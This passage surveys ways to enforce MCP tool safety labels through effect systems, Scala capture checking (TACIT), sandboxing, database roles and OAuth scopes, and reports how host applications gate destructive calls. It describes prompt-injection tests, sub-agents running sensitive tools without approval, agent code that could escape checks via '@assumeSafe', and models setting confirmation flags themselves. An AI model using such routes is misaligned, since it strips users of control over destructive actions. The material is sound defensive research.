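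The compiler's rule is still useful, since many programmers declare their methods' exceptions accurately. But a tool supplier who faces too many compiler errors could likewise find accurate declarations inconvenient and declare every effect for every tool. A host would then have no basis for skipping any prompt.

### Where trust returns

A compiler can't check the assumptions its proof starts from. In the `clean_up` example, the compiler found the deletion because Γ listed `delete` in the type of `delete_note`. If Γ had listed `read` there instead, the compiler would have accepted the false signature, along with every function built on it.

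Somebody has to declare by hand the effects of primitives, which are the basic operations for files, networks and memory, and of foreign functions, which are written in another language. Haskell lets a programmer import a function from C and give it a pure type, even if the C code deletes a file. The compiler can't verify that the function is pure because it doesn't analyze the C code.

Most practical languages also have deliberate escape hatches. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` runs an action that affects the outside world and returns a plain value, so the surrounding code can have a pure type. Programmers can legitimately use it to print debugging messages or wrap a foreign function that has no visible effects. But it could also hide `delete_note` inside a function that appears to do arithmetic. Lucassen reports that the 1986 design needed "effect loopholes", and that hiding private memory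 effects reduced the need for them.

These weak points are at least easy to find. A reviewer can search a Haskell project for `unsafePerformIO` and foreign imports, or use a compiler mode called Safe Haskell, which forbids code from importing modules marked as unsafe. A mistake in an MCP hint, by contrast, could be on any tool. With an effect system, the reviewer can concentrate on the primitives and escape hatches, and the compiler checks the rest of the code.

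A compiler can't check what a remote service does. Like DCIChecker, it can detect that `delete_note` sends a request to a company's web service, but not what the service does with the request. The developer can declare that the request has the effect `delete`, but this is again an unchecked declaration by the supplier.

Suppliers would also have to change languages or adopt new tools. The large samples of server code described earlier came from Python projects and npm packages, and neither Python nor JavaScript has a built-in effect system.

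### What a verified "write" leaves open

Even a correct effect can be too general to help a user decide whether to approve a tool call. Suppose the compiler proves that a tool's only effect is to write to the notes database. The tool might save a new shopping list or replace the user's tax records with an empty page. Both are writes, and whether a write destroys data depends on what the database already contained.

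Finer effects can help. If the database library has separate operations for adding, overwriting and deleting, with a different effect for each, the compiler can keep them apart. It could then check parts of all four MCP hints:

| Hint | What a compiler could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | the code has no effect that adds, overwrites, deletes or sends | changes made by a remote service |
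| `destructiveHint: false` | the code never overwrites or deletes | harm from additions, such as an unwanted email |
| `idempotentHint: true` | some simple cases | many tools that are safe to repeat |
| `openWorldHint: false` | the code makes no network requests | untrusted text already in the database |

Idempotence is the hardest of the four to check. Lucassen notes that code is idempotent if it only reads memory or only writes without reading. He also requires the repeated call to return the same value, which the MCP hint does not. Code that reads and writes the same locations is generally not idempotent. A compiler using this rule would correctly flag "delete the oldest note" as possibly not idempotent, because it reads the collection to find its target and then changes it. But the compiler would also flag adding the tag "work" if the code first checks which tags the note has, even though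 repeating that call changes nothing.

An effect type cannot show that a particular note matters to its owner. A system could have separate effects for tax records and shopping lists, but only if someone had already sorted the notes into those groups. Similarly, `delete` is the right effect whether the user has three backups or none.

### ETAS, an effect-typed language for agents

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. Its language has built-in constructs for tools, agents and workflows, and its compiler checks the operations that each may request.

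Two of the incidents they cite show what they hope to prevent. A user of OpenAI's Codex reported that a sub-agent assigned to a read-only code review had generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. The project's files were unchanged, so checking only those files would not have revealed the image. In Goose, another coding agent, a parent session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran such tools without asking.

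ETAS adds a third part to the judgement:

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A

Here ε is the set of operations that may reach the code's caller, and A summarizes the operations the code may request and their order. The two can differ when a handler intercepts a request. Suppose a reviewing agent requests `delete_note` under a dry-run handler, which skips the deletion. The handler removes `delete` from ε, as it would in Koka, but the request stays in A. ETAS can therefore reject a reviewer that tries to delete notes, even if the dry-run handler would skip the deletion. Without that check, the attempt could go unnoticed until somebody ran the reviewer with a handler that performs the deletion.

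Because A preserves order, it can support rules that a plain set can't. (*Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems* (2018) belongs to an older line of work on effects whose order matters.) In ETAS notation, a rule for the notes server could be:

`Approval.request >> Notes.delete`

It requires a request for approval before any deletion. The compiler compares every sequence that A allows with the sequences that the rule permits, and there are three possible results:

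| What the code may request | Result |
|---|---|
| an approval, then possibly a deletion | the compiler accepts it |
| a deletion, then an approval | the compiler rejects it |
| the right order on one branch, the wrong order on another | the compiler accepts it but adds a monitor, which stops the wrong branch at run time |

Summaries combine across calls, so the rule also applies to a deletion that the workflow delegates to another agent. This addresses the failure in Goose, as long as both agents run inside the checked program.

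### What ETAS checks at run time

The compiler can't predict what a language model will propose, so ETAS checks each proposal as it arrives:

1. The program checks that the proposed tool is on the agent's list and that the arguments fit its schema.
2. Any active monitor checks that the operation is allowed at this point in the sequence.
3. If no handler intercepts the operation, the host checks that it belongs to the declared effects.
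4. The host runs a function called `grant`, which examines the exact arguments and the history of the run before allowing the operation.

Approval depends largely on the last check. The ordering rule covers only the names of operations, not their arguments. After one request for approval, it permits any number of deletions, so a program could ask about one note and then delete five. The rule also requires only that the program has asked, whatever the answer. In the example by Tan and colleagues, an ordinary `if` statement tests the person's answer, and the host must check that the person consented to that particular change.

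Tan and colleagues prove that a program's requests stay within A and that the operations the host carries out stay within ε. The proofs assume that every external operation passes through the host's checks and that the host's primitives have no unreported effects. If an agent can open a network connection that bypasses those checks, or a primitive declared as `read` also writes, the proofs don't apply. Other effect systems have the same weak points.

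### How well ETAS has been tested

The safety tests are small. Tan and colleagues wrote Nomo, a 7,671-line coding agent, in ETAS and tested the 1,417 lines that control how it reads files. In ten scenarios with scripted model replies, four runs finished normally and six stopped where the researchers expected. The compiler was also tested on six short programs. It correctly accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate faults, such as a missing approval or an approval that came after the change.

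The researchers checked the ordering rules separately and much more thoroughly. They wrote an independent model in Python and compared it with a direct reading of 384 rules, on every sequence of up to six approve, write and read operations. All 419,712 comparisons agreed. This is good evidence that the translation from rules to monitors is correct, but the check didn't cover the rest of the compiler or the host.

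None of these tests involved an attacker or a live model choosing dangerous tools. They also don't measure how often the compiler rejects harmless programs, or how many extra prompts a user would see. In other tests, the compiler's optimisations cut running time by 23.2% on 26 synthetic workflows, compared with unoptimised ETAS code, and passes that trim the model's input cut input tokens by 67.8% on 12 others. These savings could attract developers to the language, but they don't make its declarations more reliable.

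ETAS is most convincing for an organisation that writes its own agents and controls the host they run on. It could define `delete` precisely, route every deletion through one operation and have the compiler check all the code above that operation. For a tool on someone else's server, the program would need an imported signature. If the supplier of a remote `delete_note` declared it as `read`, the ETAS compiler would treat a workflow that deletes notes as one that only reads them.

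## Capability types and enforced permissions

An effect system analyzes code to determine what effects it may have. Another approach restricts what the code can access, so it can't cause an effect unless someone has given it the means. A function that never receives access to the mail server can't send an email, regardless of its label or any planted instructions.

### Why a capability must be unforgeable

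A capability is a value that a program must hold to cause a given effect. In the notes server, the capability for sending email could be an object called `mailer`, which `share_note` would need and `list_notes` would not.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966 as unforgeable tokens that control access to resources. Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, sets out the object-capability model, in which the tokens are ordinary references to objects. Code can get a reference only by creating the object or receiving the reference from code that already holds it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through operating systems such as Hydra and Fuchsia, the CHERI hardware design and the programming languages E and Joe-E.

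The capability model depends on nobody being able to forge a reference. If the server identified its mail connection by the text "mail-1", any code that guessed or copied this text could send email, and an attacker could put the text in a planted instruction. In a memory-safe language, code can't build an object reference out of text or numbers, so a reviewer can determine the most a piece of code could do from the references it received. This holds even if a language model writes the code. In *LACUNA* (2026), a language model fills gaps in a program, and the code it writes can use only the capabilities available at each gap.

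A program can give one step access to `mailer` without giving it to the next. MCP tool calls don't work this way, because a tool's name is just text. A model that has read a planted instruction can write `share_note` as easily as `list_notes`. The host can remove `share_note` from the tool list, but then the model can't use it for legitimate requests either.

A weakness of traditional capabilities is that a function can contain a reference to `mailer` that is hidden from code that receives the function. A type system can make the reference visible.

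### Capture checking in Scala 3

Scala 3 is a general-purpose programming language with an experimental feature called capture checking. A function captures a capability if its body uses one from its surroundings, and the compiler records this in the function's type:

| Type | Which capabilities the function may use |
|---|---|
| `A -> B` | none (a pure function) |
| `A ->{mailer} B` | `mailer` and no others |
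| `A => B` | any |

The names in braces form the capture set, which is an upper limit, like a declared effect. The compiler also tracks indirect access. In Scala's *Capture Checking Basics*, a `Logger` object holds a file system `fs`, so its type is `Logger^{fs}`. A function that only writes log entries still isn't pure, because the logger it uses can reach the file system.

Odersky and colleagues print an example from their tests, in which an agent tried to copy confidential text into a file:

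```scala
classifiedRecs.map { content =>
  outFile.write(content)
}
```

`map` applies a function to the confidential text and accepts only pure functions. The compiler reasons as follows:

1. `outFile` came from a tracked file system, so it is a capability.
2. The function's body uses `outFile`, so the function has the type `String ->{outFile} Unit`.
3. `map` requires the type `String -> Unit`, whose capture set is empty.
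4. The set {outFile} doesn't fit inside the empty set, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

The compiler can also stop code from keeping a capability for later. For example, a library can lend a file to one block of code and close it when the block ends. If the block returns a function that would write to the file afterwards, the compiler reports an error, because the function's type has to include a reference to the file that has no meaning outside the block. Similarly, code that borrows `mailer` for one approved task can't save it for another, although it can send any number of emails before the block ends.

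A capture set identifies capabilities, not the operations performed with them. If one `notes` object offers both reading and deleting, `{notes}` covers both, but library authors can separate them. Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* describes data structures whose mutating methods are marked `update`. Code with a reference of type `Buffer` can only read the buffer, while code with a `Buffer^` can also change it. A notes library built this way would have a compiler-checked version of `readOnlyHint`. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a way to exclude a kind of capability from a type. If a library put all its network capabilities in one kind, a function type that excluded that kind would come close to `openWorldHint: false`.

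Capture checking is fairly fast. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it took less than 15% of the total compilation time for Scala's standard library.

### A summarizer that cannot share notes

For the notes server, the library's author could write:

```scala
class Mailer extends SharedCapability

def share_note(id: NoteId, to: String)(using Mailer): Unit

def digest(notes: List[Note],
           summarize: List[Note] -> String): String =
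  summarize(notes)
```

The first line makes `Mailer` a tracked capability. `using Mailer` means code can call `share_note` only where a mailer is available. `digest` accepts any pure summarizing function.

Suppose an agent writes a function that joins the note titles into one line. The function captures nothing, so the compiler accepts it. If a planted instruction then leads the model to add a call to `share_note` with an attacker's address, the function's type becomes `List[Note] ->{mailer} String`, and the compiler rejects it. Moving the call into a helper function doesn't change the result, because the helper also captures `mailer`.

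The guarantee ends when `digest` returns. The summary is an ordinary string, so a later line of the program could email it if a mailer is available there. Preventing that requires protecting the text itself.

### TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built such protection into TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system for running programs that agents write. It is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification:

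1. The agent writes a short Scala program and sends it as the argument of a tool call.
2. The compiler accepts or rejects the program. If it rejects it, the agent gets the error message and can try again.
3. TACIT runs the accepted program in a Scala session, which can keep variables from one call to the next.
4. The program reaches files, commands and the network only through a library that requires capabilities.

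The library grants each capability for one block of code. `requestFileSystem` gives access to one folder, `requestNetwork` to a list of hosts and `requestExecPermission` to a list of commands. The library checks each path, host or command at run time, because a program may not compute these values until then.

The researchers trust the compiler, the library, the runtime and an optional local language model. They treat the cloud model that runs the agent as a possible attacker, along with the agent's own setup, all the code it submits and all text from files, websites and tools. TACIT is meant to stop confidential data from reaching an unauthorised destination, including the cloud model's own conversation, and to stop planted text from triggering actions beyond the agent's capabilities. Planted text may still mislead the model, but any code the model writes in response has to pass the compiler.

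Confidential text arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the text with a pure function, but the result stays in the wrapper. If the code prints the result, the user sees the real text and the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. To summarize a confidential note, such as "tax records 2025", the agent's code passes the wrapped text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary. The user can then read the summary, which is never exposed to the cloud model that requested it.

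This prevents a leak that an ordinary sandbox would miss. The agent has permission to read the file and to contact the cloud model, and the leak occurs when it sends text from the file to the model.

### Safe mode

Full Scala has features that can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. A type cast, for example, could give a function that captures `outFile` the type of a pure function. The compiler therefore has a safe mode for untrusted code, which forbids features such as unchecked casts and runtime reflection. Code in safe mode can use global objects only if they are themselves safe.

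Safe mode doesn't forbid exceptions, even though an error message could contain confidential text. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, exceptions are too common to control in types, because almost any code can run out of memory or divide by zero. Programs can catch them at run time instead. In TACIT's tests with confidential data, the system hid the error messages from the agent.

*Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* (Mazur) introduces safe mode as an experimental feature. According to the project's documentation (lampepfl, *TACIT*), TACIT at first used a temporary substitute that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns. A later version of the documentation (Glama, *TACIT*) lists safe mode as on by default alongside that search.

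### How TACIT performed in tests

The main safety test used a software project with a folder of secrets, such as API keys and confidential documents. The researchers paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran all 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once without. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

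| Model and type of trial | Secure with wrappers | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Sonnet resisted all of the injections unaided, so they hardly distinguish the two conditions, and most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. The main argument for TACIT is that, with the wrappers on, the agent never receives the secret text, so a leak would require a flaw in the compiler or the library. The trials are a modest test for such flaws, and they don't measure whether the agent damaged any files.

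The wrappers didn't make the agents less useful. On the ordinary tasks, Sonnet answered correctly in 99.2% of trials with wrappers and 83.3% without, while MiniMax did so in 90.0% with and 88.3% without. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's 83.3% is partly an artefact, because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also adapted AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark set in a simulated bank, office, Slack workspace and travel agency. Across two other models, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counts as a success for the attacker. CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks the origin of data at run time, also let through one attack in 1,926.

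| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro: CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro: TACIT | o4-mini-high: CaMeL | o4-mini-high: TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The table shows the share of user tasks completed. With TACIT, o4-mini-high completed far fewer workspace and Slack tasks, so Odersky and colleagues' description of the two systems as comparable seems generous for that model.

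Further tests measured whether writing Scala makes agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models did slightly better with Scala than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The compiler rejected between 0.32% and 7.93% of their programs, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without, a difference of about five bugs.

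The τ²-bench result shows that the models can write typed Scala, but it is less informative about capabilities, because the models may rarely have run into a capability restriction. The printed signature of `cancelReservation`, for example, takes a reservation number and returns a reservation, and includes no capability. SWE-bench Lite and the main safety test did use tracked file access. None of the tests measured how many approval prompts a user would see.

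### What stays trusted

The compiler itself has bugs. The basic theory of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument. One early gap involved `@assumeSafe`, an annotation programmers use to vouch for code that safe mode would reject. An agent that could add `@assumeSafe` to its own code could escape the restrictions. The release notes for a test version, *github scala/scala3 3.8.3-RC2*, list a change that disallows this, and those for the next release, *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1*, list further fixes to safe mode.

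The compiler relies on the programmer's claim that a module marked `@assumeSafe` is safe. Some of these modules only have effects that a caller can't notice, such as storing earlier results to save time, but others have effects that a caller can notice. The Scala documentation outlines a `CheckedMailer` that shows the user each email and sends it only if the user agrees. If agent code has no other way to send mail, it can't send any without the user's approval. But the outlined `sendMail` method doesn't require a capability, so a function that the compiler considers pure could apparently still call it.

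Any wrapper around a third-party tool has the same weakness, because a person or an agent writes its type by hand. If that type repeats a supplier's false hint, the compiler will accept it, as ETAS would. TACIT lets pure functions call `chat`, which sends text to another language model, and this is safe only if that model stores nothing and has no tools of its own. In the AgentDojo tests, the printed signatures of `sendEmail`, `deleteEmail` and `sendMoney` list no capability either. Scala records a method's capabilities on the object that contains it, so the signatures alone don't show whether the compiler tracked these effects. But the agents' instructions include a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that at least some were possible there. If so, text planted in a confidential bill might redirect a payment, although none of the banking attacks succeeded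 with TACIT.

TACIT also depends on how it is set up. The agent must not keep its own shell and file tools, which would bypass the library. The agent's program chooses which folder or host to request. The first version's documentation lists no option for limiting those requests, but the later version's does, and the later version confines file access to the server's working folder by default.

Marking a file confidential doesn't stop an agent from changing it. The agent can put any text into a `Classified` wrapper and write it to the file, so it could replace the list of keys that may log in to a computer. Glama's version of the documentation warns about this and describes a setting that makes such files read-only. The compiler also can't control commands that the agent starts. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, since a program could reveal one bit of a secret through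 how long it runs.

### Limiting tools that nobody can recompile

Most existing tools aren't written in Scala, and users often can't see the tools' code. Restricting the program that runs a tool can still make the tool's declaration true.

OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, has a function called `pledge` that a program calls to declare which kinds of operation it will need from then on. After calling `pledge("stdio rpath")`, for example, the program can open files for reading and keep using files already open. If it tries to delete a file or open a network connection, the operating system terminates it by default. The program can give up more permissions later but can't get them back.

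The supplier writes this declaration, much as it would write a hint, but the operating system enforces it. A dishonest supplier can still leave out the call. The person running the program can instead impose a pledge from a small launcher, but a program that wasn't written for those limits may crash. Timing also matters, because a program that opened the notes file for writing before its pledge can keep writing to it.

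WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, takes the capability approach. A WebAssembly program can't reach files or the network by default, but the host can provide access, for instance to one folder, through WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* explains that a capability doesn't exist for the program unless the host provides it. The user doesn't need the tool's source code, but somebody must have compiled the tool to WebAssembly. For other programs, VirtusLab suggests containers or lighter tools such as Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux.

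These limits usually apply to a whole program, while MCP hints apply to single tools. If one process runs both `list_notes` and `delete_note`, it needs permission to delete, and that permission lets `list_notes` delete too. To enforce the read-only label on `list_notes`, the developer has to run it in a separate process with fewer permissions.

### "Read-only" enforced by a database role

Databases can separate reading from writing more precisely. `run_query` needed the label "destructive" because it accepts any SQL statement, but the database can restrict what those statements do without changes to the tool's code. TACIT's documentation has a similar function, `query(sql: String)`, which requires permission to use the database. Its type covers both reading and deleting, so it would benefit from the same restriction.

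In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can create a role (a kind of account) that may only read the table of notes:

```sql
CREATE ROLE notes_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON notes TO notes_reader;
```

The server then uses this role whenever it runs `run_query`. The database accepts `SELECT title FROM notes` and refuses `DELETE FROM notes`, regardless of how the model phrases the statement or what the tool's author intended. Unless someone gives the role more permissions, no statement sent under it can directly add, change or delete a note.

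Some statements can still change the notes indirectly. Suppose the database contains a function, `purge_old_notes()`, that deletes notes. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, so the deletion would fail if the caller lacks permission to delete notes. But an administrator can also define a function to run with its owner's permissions, and by default every role may call it. `SELECT purge_old_notes()` would then delete notes even though it looks like a read. To prevent this, the administrator can withdraw permission to call such functions. The server can also run each query in a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL blocks changes to the notes even from functions. The server must then stop the query from ending that transaction and starting another.

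The role also does not keep the notes confidential. `SELECT * FROM notes` returns every note, including the tax records, and the host passes the result to the model. If the agent can also call `share_note`, a planted instruction can make it share them. An administrator can limit the role to certain columns or rows, so that `run_query` returns titles but no text, but somebody has to decide in advance which notes are private.

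The role has no effect outside the database. The server's own code could save every result to a file, send it to an analytics company or email it. If the server also holds an administrator's password for `delete_note`, a dishonest or careless developer could use that password for `run_query` too. The role therefore supports the label `readOnlyHint: true` well for the notes table, but the host would also need a limit on the server process to rule out changes elsewhere.

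| Possible event | With the `notes_reader` role |
|---|---|
| A query deletes notes directly | the database refuses it |
| A query calls a function that deletes notes | depends on the function's permissions |
| A query returns private notes to the model | possible, unless the role excludes them |
| The server emails the results | possible |
| A very large query slows the database | possible |

### Narrow OAuth scopes

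If the notes are in an online service, the user can't create a database role there. Many services instead offer OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The program receives a token that covers certain scopes, such as reading mail or sending it, and the service checks the token on every request. Google, for example, has a scope called `gmail.readonly`. An MCP server can't use a token with only this scope to send or delete mail, even if it offers a tool for doing so.

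Users can only grant the scopes a service defines. If a notes service has a single scope for reading and writing, the user can't grant one without the other. Servers also tend to request one token for all their tools, so a `delete_note` tool mislabelled as read-only can use the write permission that `add_note` needed. Separate tokens for reading and writing would avoid this, but would require a second login.

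The protection a scope gives the user also depends on who enforces it. If an independent developer writes the MCP server and the notes company runs the service, the company's checks limit what the developer's server can do. If the notes company supplies both, the user has to trust the same company that wrote the hint to enforce the scope. The scope can still catch the company's programming mistakes, but the user has no outside check on what the company does with the notes.

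## How host applications act on declarations

A tool's label has no effect unless something enforces it or the host acts on it, and few hosts act on labels. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source hosts handle an ordinary tool call. In 39 of them, marking the tool as destructive did not change how the host handled the call.

### What a host can do with a hint

A host can ignore the hints and ask the user to approve every call, or never ask. It can skip the prompt for tools marked read-only, or add a warning for tools marked destructive. It can also pass the hints to a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call. For example, a rule might block open-world tools once the session has read private data.

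A hint is useful only if it changes what the host would otherwise have done. For example, `destructiveHint: true` adds no prompt if the host already asks before every tool call, and `readOnlyHint: true` removes no prompt if the host never asks. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog called confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations. According to the post, no known client showed the hints in its prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on.

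Many applications have no confirmation prompt that a hint could influence. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% can hold a tool call until a person responds. NextChat, by contrast, sends the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. In 77.2% of the applications, users can switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and the application then runs whatever is switched on. A fifth of the applications have neither control.

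Majeed and colleagues used a language model to classify the code. In a manual check of 30 applications, 96.5% of its labels were correct. Their figure counts any approval step in the code, even one that may be off by default. For example, they say the chat application 5ire asks for approval before each tool call, while Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two teams may have examined different versions or settings.

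### Codex CLI

Of the 41 hosts, Yao and colleagues class only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, as deciding from annotations. Its developers have changed the rule several times. At first, annotations triggered approval prompts only for tools from connected apps. *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers* (colby-oai) extended the prompts to servers that users add themselves. On 20 February 2026, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) made a destructive label override a read-only one. Yao and colleagues later found a third version of the rule in the source code.

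| Tool | Before 20 February | From 20 February | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` (read-only, non-destructive) | runs | runs | runs |
| `add_note` (non-destructive, closed) | runs | runs | runs |
| `delete_note` (destructive) | asks | asks | asks |
| `share_note` (non-destructive, open) | asks | asks | asks |
| a tool marked both read-only and destructive | runs | asks | asks |
| a tool with none of the hints set | runs | runs | asks |

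The last row is the most important. Under the February version of the rule, the host prompted the user only if a hint gave a reason to, which is the opposite of the protocol's defaults. A supplier could avoid the prompt for a tool that deletes data by leaving out the hints. Under the later version, the host also prompts the user when hints are missing.

Codex also handles `share_note` better than a rule based on `destructiveHint` alone, because a tool that isn't read-only can skip the prompt only if it is both non-destructive and closed-world. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that Codex deliberately requires approval for any tool annotated as destructive, even if it also has a read-only hint.

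Users can override the labels. Codex first checks for a setting for the individual tool, then for one covering the whole server, and otherwise uses its automatic rule, as Zeng (2026) explains in *Add server-level approval defaults for custom MCP servers*. Codex also has an optional "writes" mode, which checks only `readOnlyHint`, according to *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026). In that mode, Codex would ask for approval of `add_note` too.

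A user can also have a second AI agent review approval requests in their place. This reviewer denies actions it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. But according to OpenAI, the reviewer evaluates only actions that already need approval. If a supplier falsely marks a tool that deletes data as read-only and non-destructive, the call reaches neither the user nor the reviewer.

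### Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has used two of the hints but is now moving away from them. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes two ways of running an agent. In the older "Local" sessions, `readOnlyHint` affects whether the user has to approve a call before it runs. `openWorldHint` affects whether the user has to confirm the result before the model reads it, which gives the user a chance to spot planted instructions.

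VS Code will remove Local sessions in February 2027. Its guidance for the Copilot sessions that replace them tells tool suppliers not to assume that `readOnlyHint` lets a tool skip approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". Approval depends instead on the session's permission level, the organisation's policy and the user's earlier approvals.

VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels. "Manual permissions", the default, prompts the user about anything their settings don't already allow. "Assisted permissions" has a language model evaluate each call and prompts the user about those it doesn't approve. "Allow all" never prompts. Because the model in "Assisted permissions" evaluates every call, a false read-only label doesn't let a call skip review, whereas in Codex it does. The documentation warns that the model can still make mistakes.

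For terminal commands, the editor checks the command itself against rules instead of relying on a label for the tool. One tool runs every command, so any fixed label would have the same problem as the label on `run_query`. The editor runs common read-only commands automatically and prompts the user about risky ones such as `rm`. VS Code describes this as a convenience, not a security boundary, since an obfuscated command can evade the rules.

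### How servers confirm destructive calls

A host that doesn't consult a person isn't necessarily a problem if the server does. Yao and colleagues therefore studied both servers and hosts to find out how often either one consults a person.

The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry: the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random. A rule-based program, the extractor, searched the code for tools that looked destructive. Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, then independently read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the tools destructive, meaning that a call to the tool could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Because the extractor misses many tools, the researchers also had the models list every tool in 40 of the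 repositories and used the results to adjust the estimates.

| Tier | What the server does by default | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | has no destructive label and asks nobody | 70% |
| T1 | has a destructive label but asks nobody | 20% |
| T2 | accepts a confirmation that the model can supply, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | asks the user through the host, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
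| T4 | refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Only T4 guarantees that a person decides. The T3 and T4 estimates are rough because they come from only eight repositories.

Even servers that use elicitation often don't require the user to answer. A review of every sampled repository that mentions elicitation found 168 tools that ask the user by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a flag that the model can set instead, 30 proceed anyway, and 38 refuse.

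Some server authors expect the host to ask for confirmation. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation step on the grounds that "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

### What the 41 hosts do

Most of the 41 hosts in the study do not do this kind of gating by default. The study covers 25 applications and 16 software development kits, which are libraries for building agents.

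| Default for an ordinary MCP tool call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| asks the user | 7 |
| decides from the hints (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| lets a language model decide (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| has no approval step | 32 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step are all 16 kits and 16 of the applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. Developers who build applications with the kits decide whether to require approval. Twelve of the kits offer an approval option or a way to add a check before each call, but the developer has to switch it on.

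Of those 32 hosts, 26 also don't show the server's questions to the user by default. One database server in the registry asks for confirmation before it drops a database, but proceeds if the host can't relay the question. Connected to Cline or LibreChat in their default setup, it would drop the database without asking anyone.

The researchers checked some of their readings by running a small notes server with seven hosts. When its `delete_note` tool had only a destructive label, one coding agent and four kits deleted a note without asking. The coding agents Codex CLI and Crush asked first. When Codex ran without a user present, it refused the call.

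In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, the label also failed to stop any of the planted deletions that models attempted. A confirmation flag did little better, because the models often set it themselves.

### Pairing tools with applications

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. For the 25 applications, no one would have to approve it in 60.7% of pairs. The application prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs, and the server does in 2.9%.

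The result depends mainly on which applications are in the sample. Because servers rarely ask for approval, the unapproved share is close to the share of applications without an approval step, which is 16 of 25, or 64%. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. Adding the 16 kits instead raises it to 74.9%. These figures weight applications equally regardless of how widely they are used, so they don't measure the share of real deletions that goes unapproved.

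Using models to label the tools introduces some error. Two people checked 60 of the tools. They agreed with the models on the tier of 58, and on whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove the label from about 12% of the tools marked destructive. It probably wouldn't change the 60.7% much, because that figure depends on the applications' defaults.

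AI agents also traced the hosts' code. A second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

### Asking unless the label says "safe"

Yao and colleagues then calculated that the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% if every host prompted unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, which is roughly what the protocol's defaults imply. If every host instead relayed the servers' questions, the share would fall only to 56.7%, because so few servers send any.

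The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool is marked as safe and the server doesn't confirm the call. Changing the host's default can't help here, because the host follows the label under this rule. Some of these labels are correct, though. `share_note` would be in this group with its correct label, `destructiveHint: false`, because the study counts sending a message as destructive and the MCP schema doesn't. The host would still prompt for it under Codex's rule, which uses `openWorldHint`, or under a rule that skipped prompts only for read-only tools. The coders may also have inflated the figure by mistakenly classing harmless tools, such as a renaming tool, as destructive.

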